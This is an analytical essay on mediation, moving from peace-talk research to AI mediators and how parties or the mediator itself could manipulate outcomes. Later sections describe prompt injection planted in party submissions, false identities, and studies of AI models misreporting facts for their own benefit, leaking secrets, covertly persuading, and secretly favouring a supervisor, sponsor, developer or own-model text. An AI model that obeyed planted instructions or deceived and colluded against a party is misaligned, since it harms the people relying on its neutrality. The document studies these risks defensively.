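Angola shows that a peace agreement can be signed without bringing peace. Menninga gives the Lusaka Protocol of 1994, which the United States, Russia and Portugal helped the UN to broker, as an example of several mediators succeeding together. Pospieszna and Schneider (2011) list the same agreement among three mediated settlements that failed to pacify the country. Menninga also checked whether agreements stopped the violence, at least in the short term. The balance of the mediating team affected the outcome, but not in the way she had expected.

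The kind of war matters for similar reasons. Savun, Rauchhaus and Lee mainly studied disputes between states, where much of the difficulty may lie in what each side is hiding. In a civil war, at least one side often has to disarm or share power, and its main worry is what the other will do afterwards. We shouldn't expect the same mediator to be best at solving both problems. A neutral expert might be better at establishing who would win a war, and a powerful ally at persuading a government that it can safely stop fighting.

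### Trust in the laboratory

Laboratory experiments avoid the selection problem because the researchers decide who gets a mediator. In the border-dispute experiment by Wilkenfeld and colleagues, mediators who could only relay messages didn't raise the students' payoffs. According to Fey and Ramsay, only mediators who could also offer aid and arms sales or threaten sanctions raised payoffs and shortened the crises. Some of the gain in payoffs may have been the aid itself.

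A more recent experiment, reported in *When Does Mediation Work?* (Brunetti, Ferreira and Tarroux, 2026), tested mediators without such powers. Participants did a task in which it was unclear whether a better result reflected effort or luck. They then bargained in pairs, and their relative performance determined what each would get if they failed to agree. Each pair could therefore argue about whether the better performer had earned more or had just been lucky.

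Some pairs bargained without help. Others received a mediator's recommendation, a mediator's view of what would be fair, or a recommendation that combined the views of several mediators. None of these kinds of help systematically produced more, faster or fairer agreements.

In the preliminary results, however, people who trusted the mediator reached more agreements, took less time and divided the gains more fairly than people who bargained without one. This was especially true of those who received the combined recommendation. Brunetti and colleagues conclude that mediation works only when people trust the mediator.

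The researchers randomly assigned mediators but not trust in them, so the pairs that trusted their mediator may have been more likely to agree anyway. Suppose half of all pairs are easygoing and agree 80% of the time, the other half are stubborn and agree 40% of the time, and a mediator makes no difference to either. Then 60% of pairs agree with or without a mediator. If the easygoing pairs are also the ones that trust the mediator, 80% of the trusting pairs will agree, 20 percentage points more than in the group without a mediator, and the mediator will wrongly appear to have helped them.

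Trust could also result from the recommendation. A participant who hears that she deserves most of the money may decide that the mediator is sensible, particularly if the researchers ask about trust afterwards.

For a fairer comparison, researchers would ask everyone beforehand how much they would trust a mediator, including people who won't get one, and then compare the trusting people who got a mediator with those who didn't. This would show whether mediation helps trusting people. To show that trust itself makes a difference, the researchers would have to vary it, for example by giving a random half of the participants evidence of the mediator's good record.

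Brunetti and colleagues also found that the combined recommendation tended to make outcomes fairer when it was close to the midpoint between what the two people thought they deserved, or when the two people were less self-serving. Less self-serving people are probably easier to reconcile anyway. But the combined recommendation is still interesting, because participants may find it harder to dismiss several people's judgment than one person's.

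### What carries over to software

A software mediator usually has no army, no aid budget and no trade to withhold, so we can learn little about it from findings that depend on such resources. *Leanings and Dealings* reports that international organisations with significant trade leverage succeed more often. *Committing to Bargain*, which covers civil wars mediated by states between 1945 and 1999, finds that parties are more likely to negotiate and to reach a deal when the mediator is able and willing to hold them to the negotiations. Svensson's results on government-biased mediators probably depend on such resources too, because an ally that can't protect the government gives it little reassurance.

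Lee opens with an example of such leverage. In March 1975, US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger failed to get Egypt and Israel to agree on an Israeli withdrawal in the Sinai. The United States blamed Israel and refused to sign new arms deals with it. Kissinger returned in August, Israel made further concessions, and the two countries signed an agreement on 4 September. Egypt knew that the United States was Israel's friend, but also that this friendship let it put pressure on Israel. A program biased in Israel's favour could not have applied that pressure, because it would have had nothing to withhold.

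The findings on knowledge are more likely to carry over to an AI mediator. A program can study the parties and the record of earlier talks, and perhaps draw on evidence that neither party has. But Savun's results don't show how much this knowledge would achieve without the influence that usually comes with it. The evidence on go-betweens is also relevant but weak. It gives little reason to expect much from a program that only passes messages between parties who could talk directly, though such a program might help parties who can't.

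AI mediation could gain some of the benefits of a balanced team. Two rivals could each choose a program they trusted and have the two programs mediate together. This might help the rivals believe what they were told, but it wouldn't give them the protection that an allied government can offer. Menninga's results suggest keeping such a team small.

Private peace organisations may be a closer comparison for an AI mediator than states are, since they can't coerce anyone either. *Constructing the Legitimacy of Mediators* (Stroup, 2026) examined how 35 of them present themselves in public. Thirty-one heavily emphasise their expertise and 32 their humility, meaning their willingness to support local people instead of imposing solutions. Only 13 emphasise impartiality as heavily. State mediators say little about expertise and rely more on their resources and official standing. These findings show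 how mediators try to win acceptance but don't establish what makes them effective, and Stroup notes that private organisations don't usually lead high-level talks.

The historical record may be losing relevance even for states. *Blueprints and Blind Spots* (2026) reviews 395 academic articles on peace mediation, but the datasets behind the main results above mostly stop by 2005. Since then, according to USIP (2025), wars have multiplied, peace agreements have become rarer, and states have taken over more mediation from international organisations. *Disaggregated mediation* (2025) adds that mediators now often work on local or single-issue talks instead of comprehensive settlements. Stroup notes that Qatar, Türkiye and China play a growing role, and warns that having more mediators to choose from lets parties pick ones who won't press them on difficult questions.

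Selection would distort the record of software mediators just as badly. A company could advertise a high settlement rate because its customers brought it easy disputes, and a better program could have a lower rate because people used it as a last resort. But software makes it practical to run a randomized experiment, which diplomats can't do. A marketplace that handles thousands of small disputes could offer a mediator in a random half of them, then compare outcomes between the two halves, including disputes where the parties turned the offer down.

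## Manipulation by the parties and by the mediator

A mediator built on a language model can read the parties' own accounts of a dispute and reply in ordinary language, whereas the mediators in the delegation experiments could only look up an action in a plan. Free text makes a mediator useful in disputes that nobody has reduced to a payoff table, but it also gives the parties and the mediator new ways to mislead each other. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. Any mediator that talks will persuade to some extent, so the main worry is deception.

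### False reports about payoffs

The oldest kind of manipulation is misreporting what you would get without a deal, which takes no clever wording. Suppose two firms share a warehouse and ask a mediator to choose between two schedules. The early schedule is worth 4 to the first firm and 8 to the second, while the late one is worth 7 to the first and 4 to the second. If they can't agree, each firm rents space elsewhere, a fallback worth 3 to it. The mediator knows what the schedules are worth to each firm but has to ask each one what its fallback is worth. It then proposes the schedule with the highest total payoff among those that give each firm at least its reported fallback.

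If both firms are honest, the mediator proposes the early schedule, which has a total of 12. But if the first firm falsely claims that its fallback is worth 5, it appears unwilling to accept the early schedule, so the mediator proposes the late one. The second firm can block the late schedule in the same way, by overstating its own fallback.

| | Second firm is honest | Second firm claims 5 |
|---|---|---|
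| **First firm is honest** | 4, 8 | 4, 8 |
| **First firm claims 5** | 7, 4 | 3, 3 |

The first firm gains 3 by lying if the second is honest, and the second cannot gain by lying too. If both lie, the mediator finds no acceptable schedule and both lose. The first firm has the same incentive to lie as a government that exaggerates its strength.

Language models inflate their reported confidence when they are rewarded for it. In *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), models rated their confidence in their answers from 0 to 1. When the only reward was for being selected, and selection depended on reported confidence, their ratings were on average 0.218 higher than when nothing was at stake. This lifted 95.8% of the eligible agents over the cutoff.

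One defence is to pay for accuracy. When the researchers added a payment based on the Brier score, which penalises the squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome, the exaggeration fell to 0.070, but 51.6% of eligible agents still crossed the cutoff. The payment costs money and works only if somebody eventually learns the truth. If the firms agree on a schedule, for example, nobody finds out what the first firm's fallback was worth.

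Another defence is a rule under which no agent can gain by lying. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) tested two rules that lack this property, both for matching agents with partners. Models that lied under one rule often got a partner they liked at least as much as the one they would have got by telling the truth, while lying under the other often got them a worse partner. Rules that never reward lying exist for some problems but not all, as the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem shows for voting.

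A mediator that adds up whatever payoffs the parties report is even easier to exploit, because a party can multiply all its numbers by ten. Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, had each participant divide 100 points among the issues in a dispute. With a fixed total, a party can exaggerate one issue only by understating another. But a party with more at stake overall can't report that. Honest answers can also be unreliable. When the study asked participants for their preferences again after the dispute, the correlation with their earlier answers was only 0.58.

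Lying seems to achieve less when agents bargain directly. In *PieArena* (2026), a difference of one standard deviation in how often two language models lied was associated with a gain of just 1.86 percentage points in the share of the model that lied more. Miceli-Barone and colleagues found that dishonest bargainers gained nothing. A bargaining opponent can doubt a claim and hold out for a better price, but a mediator that puts every claim straight into a formula can't. In the warehouse example, one lie raises the first firm's payoff by 75%.

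### Persuasive wording and the order of arguments

Wording doesn't change whether a mathematical solution is correct, so mathematics is a good test of whether wording affects a model's judgment. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) added persuasive language to wrong solutions and asked 14 language models to grade them. The language frequently led all 14 to give inflated scores. The problem persisted when the models compared two solutions side by side.

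Most disputes have no known correct answer. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) used 15 appeal cases on which the human judges had disagreed. Four language models wrote arguments for both sides, and 20 versions of various models decided the cases. The stronger advocate typically won between 58% and about 70% of the time, depending on which model judged. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, the range was 63% to 90%.

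Swaying a judge with a better argument isn't necessarily manipulation, because a good judge should respond to one. But a party that can afford a better model to write its submissions will win more often on the same facts.

Verdicts also depended on the order of the arguments, which should not matter. Suttle and Lillis swapped the order of the two sides in the cases argued by the strongest and weakest advocates, and the verdict changed in 11% to 58% of trials, depending on the judge. Some models favoured the side that came first and others the side that came second.

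*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) reports much smaller effects when newer models compared two answers to a question. Swapping the order of the answers changed at most 6 in 100 verdicts, not counting changes that also occurred when the researchers repeated the question without swapping them. The figures for two older models were 37 and 21 in 100.

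The newer models are surely part of the explanation, but the cases also differed. Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, which give a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. In most tests, irrelevant changes reversed 30% of the verdicts these models gave with less than 60% confidence, but only 3% of those with more than 90%. Parties tend to settle obvious cases themselves, so a mediator should expect many close ones.

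Emotional language caused bigger errors. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone cut a typical typed decision model's accuracy from 99% to 42%, and the newest language models had the same weakness. The rewriting may also have made the answers less clear. A mediator with this bias would mostly hurt honest people who are upset and help calm liars.

A mediator can address order bias by considering the case twice, once in each order, and averaging the results, though this doubles the computation. Telling the model to ignore the order isn't enough. Lukassen and colleagues included that instruction in every prompt, and the typed decision models were still biased.

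A mediator can guard against persuasive wording by asking for structured reports, such as a form with boxes for the price, the delivery date and the evidence for each claim. This leaves little room for rhetoric, but the form will omit anything its designer didn't think of. Yang and Nyarko's language model held 152 interviews about the sale of a web domain, and the most common topic, public recognition or promotion, came up in 109 of them. A form that asked only about price and transfer dates would have missed it.

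### Hidden instructions and false identities

A party can also try prompt injection by hiding an instruction to the model in its submission. This can work because a language model receives both its real instructions and the parties' documents as text. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market for AI agents, treats prompt injection as a separate threat from persuasion and fake credentials. Prompt injection also needs a separate defence, because a planted instruction doesn't have to convince anyone.

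The best protection is probably to separate reading from deciding. A separate copy of the model reads each party's submission and fills in a fixed set of fields. Ordinary code then decides by applying a fixed rule to the fields. A party that plants an instruction in its submission can still corrupt its own fields, but it could have achieved as much with a false report. The instruction can't change the rule or the other party's fields. But the decision ignores anything that has no field, even if both parties think it matters.

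A party can manipulate even a fixed rule by using false identities. Suppose the first firm in the warehouse example registers a second agent with the same preferences, and the mediator treats it as a separate firm. The early schedule now totals 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 and the late one 7 + 7 + 4 = 18, so the mediator switches to the late schedule. The first firm has told the truth about its payoffs but made the mediator count them twice. Copying an AI agent for this purpose is easier than inventing a company.

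A party can also claim credentials it doesn't have. *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) tested 11 language models on decisions in areas such as hiring and customer service. Cues about a person's authority changed 5.8% of decisions on average, compared with 2.2% for demographic details. In hiring, authority cues changed 10.9% of decisions.

Verified identities help with both problems if they identify the owner and not just the program. But requiring them removes the parties' anonymity and shuts out anyone who can't get the right documents. Verification also can't stop two real firms from secretly acting as one. An easier defence against false credentials is to remove names and titles before the model reads the submissions, but sometimes the mediator needs them. In a dispute about a crack in a wall, for example, it matters whether the person who inspected it was an engineer.

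### What happens when language models mediate

In Hale and Gratch's experiment, 164 people played a seller in a heated dispute about a sports jersey, while a language model played the buyer. Each dispute had a language model as mediator, an untrained person as mediator, or no mediator. With the AI mediator, 47% of disputes ended without agreement, compared with 54% with no mediator and 58% with a human one. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

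The AI mediator suggested a trade-off at 38% of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7% for the human mediators. The sellers' messages also became less negative after the AI intervened, but not after human mediators did. There was weaker evidence that the AI helped the parties find better deals when they cared about different issues.

Yang and Nyarko's mediator, which proposed improvements to deals that people had already made, had more success. Both sides accepted 65 of its 75 proposals. People who had the mediator rated the fairness of their final agreement at 5.55 out of 7, compared with 4.84 for those who didn't. Some of the difference may come from the attention people received in an interview, which the comparison group didn't have.

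The mediator proposes changes only after the parties have reached a first deal, which gives them less reason to make false reports. Before the price is settled, a buyer who admits to an urgent deadline may have to pay more. Afterwards she can admit it safely, because the new deal replaces the old one only if she accepts it. The mediator left the price unchanged in 73 of the 75 cases and mostly added terms about payment and transfer. However, it can't help parties who fail to reach a first deal.

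Acceptance is an incomplete measure of success because people sometimes agree to terms they resent. *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025) therefore has its simulated disputants report separately whether they accept the proposal and how satisfied they are.

Neither experiment with people tested whether the mediator told each side the truth about the other. This gap is important because a mediator that only wants an agreement has a motive to lie, as Kydd showed. Hale and Gratch even gave their human mediators a bonus that depended on the parties agreeing.

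The closest evidence is about advisers. In *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026), eight language models were given a fact and reported it to a receiver whose interests differed from theirs. Without further guidance, the models reported the truth plus their own bias. For example, if the true value was 40 and a model would benefit most if the receiver acted as if it were 45, the model reported 45. A receiver that knows the bias can subtract 5, but the parties to a mediation usually don't know how strongly their mediator is biased toward a deal. Vaguer messages would mostly have left the models worse off in this test, so the test doesn't show what they would do if vagueness benefited them.

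To discourage such lies, a mediator could show each party everything it tells the other side about that party. The party could then correct false claims, but it would have no reason to correct one that helps it. If the mediator told the buyer that the seller would never go below $50, a seller who would accept $40 would benefit from staying silent. A safer restriction is to let the mediator make proposals but no claims about the other side, though this also prevents it from warning a party about a real danger.

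### How persuasive a mediator could be

An AI mediator that tried to manipulate people would be good at it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the policy issues and spent about eight paid hours researching them. In text conversations with members of the public, the debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI moved them by 4.6 points more. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human persuader. The AI was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to charity.

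These results show what a model can do when instructed to persuade, but they apply only partly to mediation. Most of the participants were discussing public policy and had little to lose by changing their minds. A firm in a dispute knows its own business, has money at stake and can consult its own AI adviser. But parties may be less guarded with a mediator they believe to be neutral, and the mediator may know both sides' secrets.

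Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) found a more reassuring result in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They had a chatbot covertly argue against people's views on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, opinions had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 after one openly persuasive conversation. On a yes-or-no question, these effects equal about 1 and 21 percentage points.

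Much of that reassurance doesn't apply to mediation. The covert chatbot rarely had a chance to argue its position, and 40% of the people assigned to it never encountered the subject. A mediator has a chance in every message, because the parties have come to discuss the dispute. The lack of opportunity only partly explains the small effect, since the estimated effect on people who did receive a covert argument was still only 0.068 standard deviations. But the chatbot also had to keep its arguments to brief asides, while a mediator can argue at length without arousing suspicion. The larger figure is therefore probably the better guide to what a mediator could do.

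Velez and colleagues found that users of the covert chatbot rated it as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it. They also suggest that independent auditors could detect covert persuasion by comparing a chatbot's answers to the same prompts over time. Auditors could test a mediator with invented disputes in which they know both sides' true positions, and check what it tells each side. This would show how the mediator usually behaves, but not whether it lied in a particular real dispute.

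A limit on length is a simpler defence. Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write messages of about 50 words and wait about a minute and a half before each reply, as the debaters did. This cut its effect by 4.2 points, or roughly 30%, and it then did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The limit reduces how much information the AI can deliver, so an honest mediator would also find it harder to explain a complicated proposal.

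Private conversations add to the danger because they let a mediator tell each side something different. Banning them would lose the benefit of confidentiality in Hörner and colleagues' model. A compromise is to let the parties report privately but require the mediator to address both at once. This would work in that model, where the mediator proposes a split that both sides see, but not in the game of chicken, where each driver must not know what the mediator told the other.

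Private reports also need protection from leaks. *MAGPIE* (2025) measured how much private information language models revealed while negotiating. Telling them explicitly which items were confidential reduced leakage by only 4.1 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.1 and 5.4 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A mediator should therefore keep secrets from the model that writes its messages. That model then can't use the secrets to find a better deal, so the fixed rule has to use them for that purpose.

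### Flexible and rigid mediators

Most of these defences make the mediator more rigid, and rigid mediators have a poor record of finding better deals. Yang and Nyarko describe older software that collected people's preferences as numbers before a negotiation and then suggested improvements to their deal. In one study of 163 pairs whose deals could have been improved, 52 used this feature and only 21 ended up with a better deal. The software didn't let people revise their preferences and required them to reopen the negotiation to get the improvement. Yang and Nyarko's language model avoided both problems, and most pairs accepted its proposals. The comparison is rough, because the older figure is for calculated improvements and the newer one is for accepted proposals. Even so, much of the difference probably comes from the model's ability to collect people's current preferences.

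A rigid mediator is harder to persuade than a flexible one, but it can be easier to deceive with false numbers. If the first firm in the warehouse example knows the rule, it can work out that claiming any fallback above 4 and up to 7 will get it the late schedule. A flexible mediator might question the claim and ask for a rental quote, but it might also believe a good excuse for not having one.

Resistance to persuasion isn't always a sign of good judgment. In Suttle and Lillis's study, the least persuadable judge was a small model with almost no time to reason. It often had no clear preference for either side, which suggests that it couldn't tell strong arguments from weak ones. Typed decision models give almost the same verdict every time they see the same case, but the order of the answers affects them more than it affects language models.

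Designers can combine the two approaches. A language model can interview the parties and draft several possible deals, while ordinary code discards any draft that breaks a fixed limit, such as a party's lowest acceptable price. Each party confirms its own limits before the code runs and can reject the final proposal. This protects the parties from planted instructions and from a model that misunderstood what they said. But they can still lie about their limits, and the model can still steer them by choosing which deals to draft.

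## Secret collusion between the mediator and one party

The defences described so far protect the mediator from lying parties, and protect the parties from a mediator that pushes for a deal on any terms. They do much less against a mediator that secretly works for one party. The damage such a mediator can do depends on its powers.

### Betrayal by a mediator that acts for both players

In the prisoner's dilemma, a corrupt mediator can defect for its ally and cooperate for the other player, so the ally gets 3 and the victim gets 0. A player who fears this may still have reason to delegate. Let b be the probability that the mediator betrays it. Delegating gives the player 2 × (1 − b) + 0 × b on average, and staying out gives it 1, so delegating pays as long as

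b ≤ (2 − 1)/(2 − 0) = 1/2.

The numerator is what an honest mediator adds to the player's payoff, and the denominator is the difference between the player's payoffs with an honest mediator and a corrupt one. If betrayal left the victim with −8 instead of 0, the player could accept at most a 10% risk of corruption. If mutual cooperation were worth 1.1 instead of 2, the limit would be about 9%, because the player would gain little by delegating.

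The limit applies to each game separately. A mediator that behaves well in many small disputes can still betray a client in a large one, so its record in small disputes is weak evidence of how it will behave in large ones.

The ally's payoff doesn't appear in the formula, but it affects how likely betrayal is. The ally gains 1 from the betrayal, so it would pay a bribe of up to 1. The victim loses 2 and could outbid the ally if it knew about the offer.

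### A leaked recommendation

A mediator that only makes recommendations can still help an ally by revealing what it told the rival. In the game of chicken with three equally likely pairs of recommendations, this leak matters when the mediator tells both drivers to yield. The ally then knows the rival will yield, so it dares and gets a payoff of 7 instead of 6.

| Mediator's draw | Honest mediator (ally, victim) | With the leak (ally, victim) |
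|---|---|---|
| **Both yield** | 6, 6 | 7, 2 |
| **Only the ally yields** | 2, 7 | 2, 7 |
| **Only the victim yields** | 7, 2 | 7, 2 |
| **Average** | 5, 5 | 5.33, 3.67 |

The ally gains 0.33 on average and the victim loses 1.33. Even if the victim discovers the leak, its best choice is to keep obeying. When the mediator tells it to yield, it knows the ally will dare, so it gets 2 by yielding and 0 by daring.

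The victim's better option is to refuse the mediator in the first place. Without one, both drivers average 4.67 in the equilibrium where they choose at random. The same formula as before gives a limit of (5 − 4.67)/(5 − 3.67), or 1/4. The victim loses less here than in the prisoner's dilemma, but it can tolerate less risk because honest recommendations gain it only 0.33 over having no mediator.

### A leaked weakness

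A mediator in confidential peace talks can secretly tell its ally that the other party is weak. In the example based on Hörner and colleagues' model, a strong ally that learns this will reject an equal split and fight. A weak party facing this ally gets about 0.30 of the prize on average, instead of 0.40. The overall probability of war rises from 14% to 22%, slightly above the 21% expected if the parties talked openly without a mediator.

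The mediator can also help its ally without causing a war. When a strong party faces a weak one, an honest mediator offers the strong party 0.64 only 69% of the time, but a corrupt one can do so every time. The weak party accepts and can't tell that anything is wrong, because an honest mediator often makes the same proposal.

Suspicion of collusion alone can ruin the talks, because the mediator's best plan leaves a weak party indifferent between admitting its weakness and claiming to be strong. If that party thinks there is even a small chance that the mediator will leak its admission to its rival, it will do better by lying.

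### Cheating that no participant can detect

In *Credible Auctions*, Akbarpour and Li (2020) studied when an auctioneer can be trusted to follow its own rules. Their auctioneer talks to each bidder privately, so it can lie to each about the others. They call a deviation from the rules safe if everything each bidder sees has an innocent explanation, meaning that an honest auctioneer could have produced it with some other set of bids. The rules are credible if no safe deviation would leave the auctioneer better off than following them.

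Their main example is the second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose the two highest bids are $100 and $60. The auctioneer can charge the winner $99 and claim that somebody else bid that much. The winner can't disprove this, so the rules aren't credible if the auctioneer wants revenue.

Akbarpour and Li prove that a revenue-maximising auction can have any two of three desirable properties, but not all three: a single round of sealed bids, rules that make honest bidding the best strategy, and credibility. The result assumes that only the winner pays and that bidders' values are independent and follow the same distribution.

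| | Single round of sealed bids | Honest bidding is best | Credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First-price auction** | Yes | No | Yes |
| **Second-price auction** | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Ascending auction** | No | Yes | Yes |

In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid, so the auctioneer can't overcharge it by exaggerating rival bids. But bidders have to guess how far below their true value to bid. In an ascending auction, the price rises until only one bidder remains. The auctioneer can invent rival bids, but the real bidder might then drop out and leave the object unsold. If the auctioneer has set the best minimum price, this risk outweighs the gain from a higher price.

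Akbarpour and Li describe a mediator who passes a seller's price to a buyer for a 10% commission. If the seller asks for $40, the mediator can quote $50 to the buyer and keep the extra $10. Neither side can detect this unless they compare what they heard.

By this standard, the mediator in the prisoner's dilemma is credible. A player who delegates to an honest mediator never gets 0, so one who delegates and gets 0 knows at once that the mediator cheated. Detection makes punishment possible, though it doesn't undo the loss.

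The three-player public goods game is less safe. Suppose all three players delegate to the strict mediator, but it secretly doesn't contribute its ally's unit. If each contributed unit gives everyone 0.5, the ally gets 2 instead of 1.5, and the two victims get 1 each. If the victims see only their final payoffs, they will assume that the third player didn't delegate, because an honest mediator would then have contributed nothing, which also leaves them with 1 each.

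The victims can't expose the collusion by comparing their information, because the ally can claim that it never delegated. Akbarpour and Li find the same weakness in the second-price auction. If even one bidder won't share its information, the auctioneer can lie about that bidder's bid. A mediator's secret ally has a strong incentive to withhold its information.

### When the operator takes a bribe

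Credibility depends on what the operator wants. A first-price auction is credible when the auctioneer wants revenue, but a bribe gives the auctioneer a different goal. *Corruption in Auctions* (2021) models an auctioneer who collects the sealed bids and then offers to lower the winning bid to the second-highest one in return for a share of the saving. If the bids are $100 and $60 and the auctioneer takes half the saving, the winner pays $60 for the object and a $20 bribe. The winner saves $20 and the seller loses $40. The other bidders notice nothing, since they would have lost anyway.

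The operator can also sell information. In public procurement, where the lowest bid wins, a corrupt official can show the other bids to a favoured firm, which then slightly undercuts them just before the deadline. *Stealed-bid Auctions* (2019) examined about 600,000 Russian procurement auctions held between 2014 and 2018 and estimated that about 9% were corrupt in this way. The estimate is inferred from patterns such as the timing of bids and earlier dealings between the firm and the official, not from proven cases.

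Honest firms adapt when they suspect corruption. According to *Detecting corruption in single-bidder auctions via positive-unlabelled learning* (2021), a firm that suspects a leak has reason to bid near the deadline, when there is no time to pass its bid on. *Imperfect Commitment in Maximal Extractable Value Auctions* (2026) notes that expected corruption can also change who takes part. A mediator could similarly lose its honest clients if they expect it to take bribes, even if it never does.

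### How an AI mediator can come to favour one side

An AI mediator can favour one party without a bribe, partly because whoever writes its instructions may be on that party's side. *Loyalty Capture* (So and Imas, 2026) asked eight language models whether a fictional company should cut an investment. The chief executive's bonus depended on that year's profit, which the cut would raise. The instructions told every model to be objective and differed only in whether the model reported to the chief executive, the board or an outside auditor.

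When the bonus was at stake, models that reported to the chief executive increased their recommended cut by 8.1% of the budget, compared with 4.3% for models that reported to the auditor. This difference could be due to chance, but a follow-up found a larger one. Models that reported to the chief executive increased the cut by 12.2% of the budget when the bonus was their supervisor's and by 4.2% when it was another executive's. Three of the eight models did not significantly favour the chief executive's bonus, but a mediator that one party has set up and supervises may still lean towards that party even if it is instructed to be neutral.

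Payment can have a similar effect. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that most of the models tested favoured a sponsor over the user. Grok 4.1 Fast, for example, recommended a more expensive sponsored product 83% of the time. Users may have a simple defence. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) found that a short request from the user removed the effect in all 12 models tested, except when the sponsored product was harmful. A party to a mediation could likewise ask for a table of the possible deals, but the table wouldn't reveal a deal that the mediator had left out.

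A mediator may also favour the company that developed it. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, had 21 models discuss 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI were more favourable to their own developer than to the other companies. The bias ranged from 0.04 for OpenAI to 0.15 for xAI, on a scale where 1 would mean entirely favourable answers about the developer and entirely unfavourable ones about everyone else. Finke and Casper found no such bias in models from Google, Meta and Alibaba. Among models from the other four companies, the newest were the least biased. The effects are small, but it would be unwise to let a model mediate between its developer and a customer.

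Even a mediator with no ties to either party may favour one without saying so. In *Silent Arbitration*, Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) gave five small and medium-sized models two opposing roles with equal authority, such as representing both buyer and seller. The models followed one role and dropped the other in 45% of responses, and half of all responses never mentioned the conflict. When the roles were buyer and seller, 62% of apparent compromises leaned towards the buyer. When the researchers asked directly whether the two roles were compatible, the models raised the conflict in 96% of responses. Parties should therefore ask a mediator about conflicts between its duties before it starts work.

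Secrets can leak even if the mediator's model is unbiased. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* describes a mediator that can interview all the parties privately at the same time. Anyone who can read its records can learn every party's secrets. If one company runs both the mediator and a party's agent, a careless or dishonest employee could pass information from one to the other.

### Favouring text from the same model

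If the mediator and one party's agent use the same language model, the mediator may prefer that agent's arguments because they resemble its own writing. To measure this, researchers have to separate favouritism from quality, since a good model may rank its own answers highly because they are good. They usually do this by comparing how different judges rate the same answer.

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models answer 620 questions from doctors and then rank all eight answers to each question with authorship hidden. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other models did, by 1.22 places on average. This bias ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In simulated conversations with patients, it averaged between 0.5 and 0.6 places.

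Hiding the authors' names doesn't prevent the bias, which fell slightly, by 0.09 places, when the researchers revealed the names. The models were therefore probably responding to something in the text, such as its style or the kind of evidence it used. The study doesn't establish which judges were right, because doctors had not finished reviewing the answers. A model might also favour its own answers because it applies the same medical standards when writing and judging.

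The evidence on related models is mixed. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested four families of older open models, using different models as writers and judges. Judges gave answers from their own family 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support than other judges gave the same answers. Controlling for human ratings of quality didn't reduce the effect. Much of it seemed linked to familiarity, because text from a judge's own family was easier for it to predict. The paper also cites a 2025 study by Spiliopoulou and colleagues that found family bias after adjusting for quality.

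*Re-Search* (2026) also found that judges rated their own model family higher than other judges did. But in *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gemma and LLaMA models slightly favoured their own families, while a Qwen model was harsher on its own. Three other studies from 2026, *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, *CAREBench* and *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, found no clear or consistent preference for a judge's own family.

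None of these studies tested mediators, but they suggest that a mediator shouldn't judge text written by the model it runs on. The risk is smaller and less certain when the text comes from a different model by the same developer. A party could exploit the bias without the mediator's cooperation by finding out which model the mediator uses and having that model write its submissions.

### Why known bias is less harmful

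Parties can allow for a bias they know about. Suppose a mediator appraises used cars and always adds $1,000 in the seller's favour. A buyer who knows this subtracts $1,000 and loses nothing.

Now suppose the mediator is normally honest, but half of all sellers bribe it to add $2,000 to their car's reported value. If the buyer subtracts the average inflation of $1,000 from every report, they will pay up to $1,000 too much for a briber's car and undervalue an honest seller's car by $1,000. Honest sellers therefore lose sales because others paid bribes.

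A party can also refuse a mediator with a known bias, or insist on adding one that leans the other way. In state mediation, governments sometimes accept openly biased mediators because the bias makes them useful, but a mediator secretly allied with one party offers the other no such benefit.

### Appointment and disclosure

Joint appointment lets each party reject a mediator with known ties to its rival. So and Imas's results suggest that an AI mediator's instructions should also make it answerable to both parties. The parties should split the fee equally and pay it whatever the result, so that neither can reward the mediator for a favourable outcome. This arrangement works less well when one party is a large company with thousands of disputes and the other is a customer with one, because the mediator's operator may favour the company to keep its business.

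A neutral operator may also lack motivation. Akbarpour and Li note that auction houses charge a share of the sale price, partly because it is hard to specify enough effort in a contract. A mediator paid a flat fee has little reason to work hard, while one paid for each settlement has a reason to mislead the parties. Low effort may be less of a problem with software, which doesn't tire during a long dispute, although its operator could still save money by using a cheaper model.

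The operator of an AI mediator could disclose who owns the mediator, who pays for it, who wrote its instructions, which model it uses and whether any party's agent uses the same model. This would reveal some secret ties, but an operator that has taken a bribe will not disclose it. Disclosure therefore works best for ties that outsiders can check, such as ownership.

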